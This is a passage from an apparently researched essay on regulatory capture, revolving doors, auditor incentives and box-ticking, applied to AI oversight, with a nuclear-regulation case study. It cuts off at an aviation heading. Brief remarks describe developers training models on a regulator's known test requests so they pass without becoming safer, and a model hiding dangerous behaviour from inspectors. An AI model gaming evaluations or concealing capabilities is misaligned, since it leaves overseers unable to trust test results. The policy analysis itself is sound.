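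Tabakovic and Wollmann tested whether examiners favoured certain firms, and applied to join them, simply because the firms did good work. Examiners were also more lenient to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, where they might also have found a job. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, but examiners who stayed were not. The patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations, which suggests that the leniency let weaker inventions through. A tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern without an explicit bargain.

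The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they use different comparisons. deHaan and colleagues mainly compared lawyers who left with other lawyers, to see who was tougher overall. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how the same examiner treated different firms. An official could earn a reputation for rigour and still make an exception for a likely employer.

SEC staff and patent examiners also build reputations differently. A large penalty against a well-known company publicly demonstrates skill, and a firm fighting the SEC has good reason to hire someone who knows how the agency builds a case. A patent examiner gains no such reputation from refusing an application. Few people notice an overgenerous grant, but the applicant's law firm does, because the examiner's name is on the cover sheet of every letter. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend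 on Context* (2025) likewise finds that researchers' conclusions about the revolving door vary with the agency they study.

Some posts at an AI regulator would resemble the patent examiner's. An official who decides in private whether a developer's safety plan is good enough would be dealing with a company that knows who made the decision. Only a handful of companies could offer the official similar work at several times the pay, which could tempt the official to be lenient. Other posts would be more like the SEC lawyer's. A tester who publishes a serious flaw that a developer missed has shown a skill that every laboratory needs, so ambitious staff have a reason to look hard for flaws. That incentive weakens if the findings stay secret, as they reportedly have at the American testing centre since June 2026. Publishing evaluations would therefore encourage thorough testing as well as inform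 outsiders.

There is less evidence about people who move in the other direction, from industry into government. In a smaller sample of 195 lawyer-case pairings, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private firms and the rest. The sample is small, and a defence lawyer may feel less loyalty to former clients than an engineer feels to a laboratory whose shares made the engineer rich. Still, the finding does not support a regulator refusing to hire anyone who has worked in the industry.

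A "cooling-off" period, which bars officials from joining a regulated firm for some time after they leave, would remove part of the temptation. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against using their results to argue for one, because it can discourage talented people from taking the government job at all, and because the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder. The warning applies especially to AI, where the pay gap is so wide. A senior engineer who could not return to a laboratory for two years would give up perhaps $2 million, on top of earning a lower salary while in office. A government could pay former staff during the bar, or limit it to the companies whose models they had personally judged.

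### When the firm chooses its own inspector

Private auditors face a more immediate conflict of interest, because the company they are judging often pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to submit yearly pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment on this system. It found that the system was largely corrupt, with auditors systematically reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher.

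The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and kept the usual arrangements for one. In the other, they randomly assigned each plant an auditor, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a separate team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new arrangements were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants in this group responded by polluting less.

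The auditors already had the skill to report accurately, since they did so once their incentives changed. A government that saw only their earlier reports might have wrongly concluded that it needed better-trained people and spent its money on that. However, the trial changed several things at once, so it does not show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeated measurements contributed most to the improvement.

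Governments could copy the first two changes for third-party auditors of AI companies fairly easily, if there were enough auditors to choose from. A levy on developers could pay the fees, and a public body could assign the auditors. Repeating the measurements would be harder. Two teams that sample the same chimney should get nearly the same number, so a large gap is evidence of cheating or carelessness. But teams testing an AI model for dangerous behaviour may honestly disagree about how to test it and what the results mean, which would make a dishonest auditor harder to detect.

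*Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments license private regulators and that AI companies buy their services. Officials would oversee perhaps five or ten regulators rather than a thousand companies. The paper concedes that private regulators might help companies cheat on the government's goals, because they have to sell to those companies. *Both eyes open* argues that a large and varied group of private regulators would probably be harder to capture than a public regulator, but its model does not include capture, so this is conjecture. The Gujarat auditors also competed for business, and under the old system plants had an incentive to choose auditors who would pass them.

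### Evidence from AI policy

Nobody has published a study of AI officials comparable to the work on patents, and until recently hardly any officials made binding decisions about AI. The available research consists mainly of interviews and news reports. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not contact anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

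| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence through research money, posts and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing only what helps | 9 |
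| Status | Deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored content, shared events and personal ties | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, and favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

Payments and gifts are a much smaller concern than influence over what officials know and think about. Several experts described companies warning of losing a race with China, or moving discussions to technical details that officials could not follow. The former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military over its own statistics. Another expert said company executives dismiss outside specialists as out of date and promote "the builders" as the only people who understand the subject. An agency with capable technical staff would be harder to influence in these ways.

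However, technical staff can bring the industry's outlook with them. Some companies help pay for technically trained staff in government, and the same former staffer said that more expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That might be because experts recognise unworkable proposals or because they have learned to see the subject as the companies do, and the interviews don't show which.

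Some of the experts did not yet see the revolving door as a major problem. Others expected it to grow once binding rules existed, because whoever wrote the first rules would be in great demand. One compared AI to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, with few credible experts who neither worked for industry nor would later move to it.

The table shows in how many interviews each channel came up, not how much influence passed through it. The researchers interviewed seventeen people chosen for their expertise and contacts, who are a reasonable source of examples but too small and selective a group for reliable percentages. Most of them did not believe that American policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, which counts against the more dramatic accounts of AI policy, although many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had.

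Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used a different method and reached a more alarming conclusion. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles from the periods around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. The team found 249 instances of these mechanisms, with at least one in 89 of the 100 articles. They urge policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency.

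The count depends heavily on what the list includes. It covers lobbying and the revolving door, but also "hyping technologies", "playing victim" and disregarding existing law. A company that exaggerates its product or infringes a copyright may be behaving badly, but it has not changed any rule by doing so. Few of the 249 instances would pass Carpenter and Moss's test as they stand, because Birhane and colleagues did not code for whether policy moved away from the public interest. They acknowledge that they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its causes, which makes their call for an emergency response hard to derive from the data.

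The choice of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the forum and 3 per cent of those from Reuters, and the revolving door appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. The forum sample was deliberately made up of articles about regulation and the industry's narratives, so the Reuters figures are a better guide to ordinary news coverage. Even the Reuters figures cover only what journalists reported, and a successful private conversation with an official seldom becomes news. Assigning articles to categories also required considerable judgement. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

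The study is more useful as a catalogue of cases to investigate. Six of its ten revolving-door cases are in the United States, three are in Britain and one is in France. In four of the ten, an official held a stake in a company while in office. Another case is the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Birhane and colleagues say it became weaker with each draft until its human rights protections were optional. Comparing the drafts with the industry's comments to see which changes followed a company's request would come much closer to a test of capture than counting mechanisms.

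### Lobbying and staff movements

Public records give some idea of how much effort industry puts into influencing policy. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI issues in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 per cent of them. In the same year, senior members of the European Commission held 77 per cent of their registered meetings on AI with industry. These figures show unequal access but not what the companies asked for, and Wei and colleagues note that many firms that favour regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

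The industry has since begun spending on elections. Birhane and colleagues describe a political fund, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry is therefore divided over regulation, and a captured agency could be hard on most developers while still serving the interests of the one whose ideas its staff brought with them.

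Several prominent officials have also gone to work for AI companies. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to the French developer Mistral and a shareholder in it, and lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have spared the company some obligations. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, joined Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American testing institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. That October, Rishi Sunak, who had set up Britain's institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, on condition that he did not lobby the government for them.

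O's case comes closest to capture, because he asked for a specific change that would benefit his company. In the other cases, the public record shows a job move but no favour. Kelly's institute had testing agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but could not block either company's models. The patent study suggests that a proper inquiry would need many decisions by the same officials, some about their future employers and some about other firms. A testing institute that evaluates a few models a year will take a long time to produce enough decisions.

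If the Washington Post was right about Collin Burns, a candidate can also lose a government post because of ties to an AI company. Excluding people from companies the government dislikes, while welcoming people from those it likes, would not reduce the danger of capture, because it would give the favoured companies more influence. It would also give their competitors good reason to distrust the agency.

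### The charge of capture as an argument against rules

Companies that oppose regulation also warn about capture. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these warnings, citing examples from Andreessen Horowitz and its co-founder Marc Andreessen. The usual warning, which follows Stigler's theory, is that large developers call for licences to crush start-ups and free software. Investors in start-ups have an obvious interest in making this argument, just as large developers have an interest in licensing.

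The tactic predates AI. Wei and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Adler of how accusations of capture helped to legitimise the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire industry. Such an accusation can be accurate and still serve the firm that makes it. But it applies equally to having no regulation, because companies can use their influence to prevent rules as well as to shape them. Anyone who thinks AI companies are powerful enough to write a licensing law in their own favour should also suspect that they played some part in the decision not to have one.

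One way to judge a company's sincerity is to compare its present position with what its leaders said before they had money at stake. Consistency is modest evidence that they believe it, but they could still be wrong. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hibbard had a product to sell when they argued with each other, and at least one of them was badly wrong. A better test is to ask who would have to comply with the rule in question, how much it would cost them, and whether the danger it addresses comes from the same firms.

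Birhane and colleagues recorded an industry argument that lawmakers misunderstand the technology, so companies are better placed to find problems themselves. It appeared in few of the articles, and the researchers treated it as a narrative that helps to justify capture, without checking whether it was true in each case. Lawmakers surely do misunderstand the technology sometimes, and Yudkowsky made much the same complaint in 2001, when he had nothing to gain from it commercially. Where officials misunderstand the technology, that is as good a reason to hire people who understand it as to drop the rule.

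## Why regulators come to check documents in place of safety

Hiring people who understand AI would not by itself keep a regulator from box-ticking. An able official with no ties to the industry may still spend most of the week checking paperwork, even knowing that a complete file proves little about a system's safety. This is because officials have to satisfy judges, politicians and auditors, who can tell whether a file is complete but mostly cannot tell whether an AI model is safe.

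### What a court can check

When a regulator refuses a licence or fines a firm, the firm can go to court, where the agency has to show its reasons. Suppose an inspector spends two weeks with a developer's safety team and becomes convinced that the managers ignore bad test results. That may be the most important thing anyone outside the company knows about it, but it is hard to prove. If the company also forgot to file a required report, the agency can prove that easily, so its lawyers will want to build the case on the missing report. After a few such cases, inspectors learn to look for missing reports first.

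American environmental law shows how a review meant to prevent harm can become a check on documents. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that an agency may approve a damaging project as long as it has properly described the damage. Opponents of a project therefore sue over gaps in the description, so agencies try to leave none. In 2020 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality reported that the average final impact statement ran to more than 600 pages and the average review took four and a half years. Many of the people who write these statements are capable scientists, but the law does not require agencies to act on their findings. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about what a statement must cover,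 which may shorten the statements but adds no new incentive to protect the environment.

Courts are right to ask for evidence, since otherwise an agency could punish a company on a hunch or to please a minister. An AI regulator could bring them better evidence than a missing report, such as internal messages or a recorded demonstration of a fault. But knowing which messages to ask for takes more skill than checking a filing date.

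### Credit and blame

Officials also have to think about what will happen to them if a decision goes wrong. Suppose a developer applies to release a medical AI model that has a 95 per cent chance of benefiting the public by 10 and a 5 per cent chance of harming it by 100. Its expected value to the public is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or +4.5, so an official who cared only about the public would approve it.

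Officials get little thanks for approvals that go well, and patients who would have gained from a refused model never find out. If an approved model does harm, its victims and reporters will want to know who signed the approval. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of a benefit worth 10 and a 5% chance of a harm worth 100, and the official gets credit for a tenth of the benefit but blame for the whole harm. Approval is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100, or −4.05, to the official, who therefore refuses, since refusal is worth 0.

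A complete file can change an official's decision if it lets them show afterwards that everyone followed the procedure. If a safe approval earns the official 1 unit of credit, and the file cuts the blame for a harmful one from 100 units to 10, then at a 5 per cent risk of harm approval is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10, or +0.45. The official therefore approves, although the risk is still 5 per cent.

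The file has helped here, because the public gets a model worth having. Since the official receives a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm, they have the same interest as the public in deciding what to approve. The problem is how the official spends the time before the decision. Suppose a proper investigation would find faults the developer could fix, halving the risk to 2.5 per cent.

| What the official does first | Value of approval to the public | Value of approval to the official | Decision |
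|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +4.5 | −4.05 | Refuse |
| Investigates | +7.25 | −1.525 | Refuse |
| Completes the file | +4.5 | +0.45 | Approve |
| Investigates and completes the file | +7.25 | +0.725 | Approve |

An official who investigates without completing the file still refuses, so the investigation is wasted. Once the file is complete, an investigation adds 2.75 in value for the public but only 0.275 for the official. If the official counts the extra work as a loss of 0.5, they won't investigate, although the public would gain more than five times that amount.

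An official becomes reckless when the file gives too much protection from blame. If the file cut the blame to a twentieth, the official would gain 0.10 by approving a model with a 15 per cent chance of harm, while the public would lose 6.5.

Conscience can outweigh these incentives. An official who valued the public's gain at a fifth of its size would count another 0.55 in favor of the investigation and would go ahead with it. This is another reason to recruit people who believe in the mission. Politicians could also base blame after an accident on whether the official had looked for the fault rather than on whether the file was complete, but they would need someone who could judge how well the official had looked.

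### What overseers can observe

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe the results. A tax office's managers can see both the forms that clerks process and the money that comes in, so they can reward results. Police chiefs cannot see what an officer does on patrol, and cannot clearly see what effect it has. In peacetime, army commanders can inspect drills and equipment, but they cannot find out whether the training works until there is a war. Wilson called this kind of agency a procedural organisation, and argued that its managers come to care more about how people do the work than about what it achieves.

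A regulator that exists to prevent rare disasters is hard to judge by its results. Suppose that good oversight of AI leaves a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year and bad oversight leaves 2 per cent. A decade would pass without a catastrophe about 90 per cent of the time under good oversight and 82 per cent under bad. After ten quiet years, a minister could hardly tell which kind the country had. But the minister could see how many inspections the agency had carried out and how quickly it had closed its files, so staff who wanted promotion would attend to those figures.

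Outside auditors have the same difficulty. The accounting scholar Michael Power traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. In *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999), he argued that organisations increasingly formalise their work to make it auditable, that audits cannot deliver all the assurance people expect, and that they often harm the organisations they examine. He also noticed that firms' internal control systems had taken on a public role.

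Under a management-based rule, where firms write their own safety plans, such checking could build up in layers. The developer's safety staff would test the model. The regulator would confirm that the developer had safety staff and a testing procedure, and the legislature's auditors would confirm that the regulator had done so on time. Even if everyone worked conscientiously, only the developer's own employees would have looked at the model. Power's book interprets a trend and explains how this layering could happen, but it does not measure how common the layering is or how often audits miss a serious fault.

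### Scarce experts and adaptable firms

Forms also spread because experts are scarce. Suppose an agency receives 240 safety plans a year and employs six people who can judge one properly, each of whom can review ten a year. The six review 60 plans and write a checklist, which generalists use on the other 180. This is a sensible way to share the experts' knowledge, and it probably catches many careless mistakes. But the checklist covers only the dangers the experts knew about when they wrote it.

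Checking documents can also drive away experts. A researcher who took a pay cut to study frontier models will not want to spend years maintaining a checklist. When that person leaves, the agency may still meet its deadlines with generalists, and so see no urgent need to recruit a replacement.

Companies meanwhile learn what regulators check. If a regulator tests whether a model refuses 500 known dangerous requests, the developer can train the model on those requests and similar ones without making it any safer against untried wording. The developer's staff can do this without being dishonest, because their employer told them to pass the test. Yudkowsky's programmers complied in the same way when they wrote code that only looked modular.

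Firms may also change how they describe a product. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, a short 2023 LessWrong post, predicts that companies will pass off a new and more dangerous model as a slightly improved old one to avoid the cost of certifying it again. This would fool an official who relied on the company's description, but probably not one who could run both models and compare their abilities.

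An agency can make gaming harder by keeping its tests secret and changing them often. Companies would then complain, with some justification, that they could not know in advance what the law required.

### The inspection experiment in Gujarat

The usual alternative to a fixed procedure is discretion. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) estimated what discretion is worth in a large experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, the Indian state where the researchers had also tested private auditors. J-PAL, a research network that runs policy experiments, explains in a summary of the same title that there are typically more polluting firms than a few qualified inspectors can handle. Regulators have therefore often chosen for themselves whom to inspect, whom to pursue and when to impose costly punishments.

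The study covered 960 heavily polluting plants in three districts. In 2008, the year before the experiment began, the average plant received about 1.2 inspections, and about 40 per cent received fewer than the rules prescribed, according to the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*. Inspectors took pollution readings at just over 40 per cent of the plants that year, and about 85 per cent of those plants exceeded a limit at least once.

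Carrying out the inspections that the rules prescribed seemed the obvious remedy. The researchers randomly picked half the plants and doubled their rate of inspection, with the extra visits assigned among those plants at random rather than by the regulator's staff. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group an inspection report came from, and Duflo and colleagues found that these officials treated similar reports alike.

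The plants with extra inspections complied only slightly more often. The inspections apparently brought some plants under the legal limit, but did not clearly change how many exceeded it several times over. Letters reminding some plants of their obligations had no significant effect on pollution or compliance.

Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak result to poor targeting, because the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose. When it chose for itself, the regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. The researchers built a model of how the regulator chose plants and how plants responded, and used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of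 random ones. They also found that the regulator chose much better than chance even though it had poor information about how much each plant polluted and was often wrong about individual plants.

The threefold figure comes from a simulation and describes only one agency. That agency had difficulty finding violators, and even after a reading more than five times the limit, officials took no action against the plant about 70 per cent of the time.

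A review board that meets Yudkowsky's competence condition still has to find the worst project. The Gujarat regulator shows that officials with imperfect knowledge can find bad performers well enough to make a difference. An AI regulator would have some advantage, since it would choose among a handful of frontier developers rather than 960 plants. However, an inspector in Gujarat could check a suspicion by sampling a chimney. An AI inspector who suspects that a model is hiding dangerous behaviour may not find out whether the suspicion was right, and so may never learn which models to suspect.

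The Gujarat regulator also had to document every action it took, and the researchers could follow a single dispute through its files. An inspection in September 2008 led to a closure order in January. The plant installed new equipment about two weeks later, but inspectors returned twice, and the regulator ordered it closed again in May. The regulator let the plant reopen in June after it changed its production process. These documents were useful because each recorded something an official had seen or decided. An AI regulator could likewise require its inspectors to write down their suspicions and what they did about them, without telling them what to suspect.

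### The case for fixed rules

A plant owner who gets ten inspections while a neighbour gets none may reasonably ask why. Under a fixed schedule, both get the same number and can plan for them, and neither has to wonder whether the other bribed someone.

Indian politicians had particular reason to worry about bribery. Until the reforms of the 1990s, businesses needed official permits for much of what they did, a system that Indians called the "License Permit Raj", and officials who could withhold permits could demand bribes for them. Manmohan Singh, who had led those reforms as finance minister, warned as prime minister in 2011 that environmental standards needed enforcement, but that enforcement must not bring back the old system. Pande and Ryan (2023), two of the researchers on the Gujarat study, quote him in a set of slides that describes India's existing environmental regulation as relying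 on commands and on large, infrequent penalties. When officials can impose or waive large penalties, firms might pay larger bribes to avoid them.

Favouritism might be a greater danger than bribery at an AI regulator. An administration that had quarrelled with one developer, as the American government did with Anthropic in 2026, could send it inspectors every month and leave its competitors alone. It could justify each visit by saying officials had judged the risk to be high. A fixed schedule would waste some inspections on well-run companies, but it would make such harassment much more obvious.

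The choice therefore depends partly on who the officials are. Fixed rules limit both the harm a corrupt or ignorant official can do and what a good one can achieve. A legislature that expects poor appointments has a reason to prefer rules, even if it knows they will lead to box-ticking.

Agencies can combine the two approaches. *Strengthening Regulatory Governance in India*, by the Indian policy institute IMPRI, describes guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which recommends that inspectors concentrate on the riskiest firms and tell firms what criteria they use. IMPRI adds that officials should review a firm's risk regularly, because a business with an excellent record can become dangerous when it changes its process or launches a new product. An AI developer with a clean record might become dangerous by letting a model operate computers without supervision.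 An agency could also choose some firms to inspect at random, as the American tax authority does with some audits. Random inspections would catch fewer violators per visit than targeted ones, but they would show what officials had missed in choosing whom to inspect and whether their choices were fair.

### The debate about regulation that backfires

Writers on LessWrong have argued, without presenting findings, that box-ticking and capture would make AI regulation worse than useless.

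In 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn published four invented stories under the title *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. In one, an employee on a company's safety team needs an agency to approve a new model. The agency objects that the model is slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. She thinks this hardly matters and worries far more about abilities that the standard safety checks missed. Congress passed the rules before anyone had invented the technique that worries her. She tells her manager that everyone knows the rules are out of date, but he orders her to work only on the approval or lose her job.

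The mechanism is plausible, since safety researchers are scarce inside companies too and a badly chosen rule can use up their time. But in the story, the manager's boss had been losing patience with her investigation for weeks because it had found nothing dangerous. If the agency disappeared, the company might simply release the model sooner.

In another story, a small group wants computing power for a harmless experiment in interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. The agency refuses without explanation, while large laboratories and defence contractors get approval by filling in a form designed around their usual requests. One character says the agency has procedures but no goals. In one of the remaining two stories, a sweeping American ban moves AI research to countries that care less about safety. In the other, a licensing rule outlaws useful free models and hands the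 market to the largest companies. 1a3orn did not expect every story to come true, but strongly expected more than one of the patterns to appear if heavy regulation passed. Fiction can show that a failure is possible and easy to miss, but not how often it would happen.

One reader replied that aircraft manufacturing probably suffers from some of these problems, yet flying is safer than it would be without substantial regulation. 1a3orn answered that people broadly agree about what makes a flight safe but disagree massively about AI, so a law might lock in the opinions of whoever happened to win a political fight. This difference matters because a checklist works best when experts agree on what belongs in it. The lack of agreement is a stronger argument against detailed prescriptive rules than against requiring companies to report accidents or let inspectors in.

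Readers of *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* replied similarly to its claim that governments are basically incompetent. One accepted that companies had improperly influenced aviation regulators but pointed out that air travel remained extremely safe overall. This reader added that no other body could replace the state in protecting the public, so anyone worried about AI should want a better regulator. Another expected AI regulation to be the usual mixture of wasteful, harmful and useful rules, and thought that one useful rule might be worth a great deal if it prevented a catastrophe.

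Tabarrok (2024) made a more general case against regulation in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*. He accepted that AI companies have poor incentives but argued that governments have worse ones. He wrote that politicians ignore harm that falls abroad or after the next election, and have strong reasons to develop AI for military use. He pointed to nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian power while racing to build weapons. He also expected even successful campaigns for regulation to go wrong. The environmental movement won some of the most powerful regulations ever passed, including the National Environmental Policy Act, but he argued that the act now obstructs solar and wind farms while exempting many oil and gas projects.

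A reader asked why anyone would then trust firms, which care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that owners do care about the future, because it affects the price they can get for what they own. A farmer about to retire will not exhaust the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm. This is a fair point about farms, but it doesn't extend to catastrophes, because a company's shares can't fall below zero however many people its product kills.

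Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, objected that advocates of regulation already knew how often it fails. They argued that the world would be in even greater danger without it. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, answered that he had seen little written about how capture might increase the risk from AI, and that he distrusted arguments for trying something terrible because the alternative was worse. He said governments might be worse than companies at making AI safe, or might use AI to establish totalitarian rule. Kokotajlo replied that the same reasoning would rule out surgery on a patient likely to die without it.

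Much of this disagreement depends on how dangerous AI would be without regulation, which neither man had a way to measure. If the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent, the worst possible law can add only 20 percentage points, and a mediocre one might remove more than that. If the chance is 10 per cent, a bad law could do far more damage than a good one could prevent.

About 0.7 per cent of the world's people die each year. Matthew Barnett, another participant, argued that if advanced AI could soon prevent most of these deaths, a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive now. Kokotajlo accepted the figure but believed that a well-timed pause would reduce the risk by more than ten percentage points. Barnett's calculation depends on a very optimistic view of what AI could do for medicine, but it includes the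 people who would die during a pause, and officials are rarely blamed for such deaths.

Kokotajlo, who did not want more regulation in general, thought that a complete pause would be harder for companies to capture than a more complicated rule, but he did not expect one. He proposed that, at a minimum, developers tell the public what their internal systems can do and publish a document stating what goals and limits each system should have and why they believe it has them. If a company's only argument was that it had trained the system to behave and had seen no sign of deception, everyone could see that it had no stronger one. The law would still require a document, but rival engineers and academics could read it too, so the public would depend less on the official who received it. This would not work for details that companies must keep secret for security, such as exactly how a model breaks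 into computer systems, because the official might be the only outsider who could read them.

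## How expert staffing fared in five other fields

No country has run an AI regulator long enough to test the predictions about capture and box-ticking. But governments have overseen other dangerous technologies for decades, often through agencies full of specialists. In each field, it mattered who wrote the rules, who worked at the agency and what the staff spent their time checking.

### Nuclear power

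Nuclear power was Hibbard's example of government workers overseeing a dangerous technology. The first of them worked for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which employed or funded many of the country's best reactor scientists. A 1954 law required the AEC both to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety. It tried to protect the public without holding back a new industry, according to the *History* by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). During the 1960s a growing number of critics said the AEC's rules were too lax on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. The AEC was badly placed to answer them, because admitting any danger would damage the industry it had to promote.

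By 1974, according to the NRC, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted one agency to promote it and another to regulate it. That October, President Ford signed the law that split the AEC. Regulation went to the NRC, while research and development went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff, so much the same experts carried on, but they no longer had to help the industry grow.

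In 1978 the NRC began stationing inspectors permanently at power plants, and it expanded the scheme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Each plant now typically has two of these resident inspectors, according to *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026). With colleagues who visit during the year, they check that valves close, pumps work and electrical equipment can supply power in an emergency. One NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed. Hibbard's inspectors inside AI design teams would have had similar access. To guard against cultural capture, the NRC normally limits an inspector's stay at one plant to seven years.

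The accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American commercial nuclear plant, barely affected the health of people nearby. Critics think the regulation behind this safety record also kept reactors from being built. In an executive order of May 2025, Trump contrasted the 133 reactors authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the two new ones that had entered commercial operation since, according to POWER magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*. He also suggested that the NRC, which charges applicants by the hour, drew out its reviews to collect more fees.

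Those numbers don't measure the regulator's effect alone. Utilities were already cancelling orders in the mid-1970s as demand for electricity grew more slowly, and cheap gas later undercut nuclear power. The two new reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took nearly four years to license and then more than eleven years to finish, so the licensing review was a fairly small part of the wait. Safety rules also add to construction costs, because builders must document components and sometimes redo work. The chief executive of Constellation, the largest American operator of nuclear plants, complained of something closer to box-ticking, saying the industry was "answering silly questions, not the important ones", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. He has an obvious interest in answering fewer questions, but he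 is also well placed to judge which ones are important.

Slow reviews also have some value to the industry. Kaufman (2025), in *Resignation of a top US nuclear regulator seen as an attack on agency independence*, cites experts who think the NRC's work protects projects from lawsuits that could otherwise end them. He also reports that hearings many consider unnecessary can cost a developer more than $500,000.

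Congress had begun to change the agency's purpose before Trump's order. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 let the NRC consider the risks of building too few reactors, such as continued pollution from fossil fuels. Trump then set deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for those on keeping old ones running. In March 2026 the NRC completed new licensing rules, which Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) describes as a move from a prescriptive to a performance-based approach. A performance-based approach suits unfamiliar designs better but requires more judgement from reviewers.

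The NRC is making this change with fewer people. Its staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to figures from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cited in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026). The article argues that the losses have not hurt the agency, which was slow even with about 4,000 employees in 2010. In September 2026 the NRC approved construction of a small reactor after 14 months, though it had once expected such a review to take 36. Most of the officials and outside parties the GAO consulted were not worried about safety or delay.

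NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks" (FedScoop, *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*). At the same hearing, he said the NRC was meeting its targets because it was reviewing applications more or less one at a time (EIN Presswire, *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*). The GAO thought it was too soon to tell whether new procedures had made up for the lost staff. The quick approval suggests that the old timetable allowed more time than needed, but it is weak evidence that the reviewers missed nothing. Any mistakes may not become clear until the reactor has run for years.

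Other changes would leave fewer independent checks. Nilsen reported that an internal document seen by CNN proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40 per cent, though not those of the resident inspectors. In November the NRC issued a rule to limit its committee of outside safety experts to legally required reviews and end its regular reviews of safety research, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

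The NRC will also let applicants reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense Departments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reported that the NRC told critics it would still review every application independently. It makes sense not to repeat experiments, but the regulator will now rely partly on evidence from the department that inherited the AEC's job of developing nuclear power, which Congress separated from regulation in 1974.

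### Aviation

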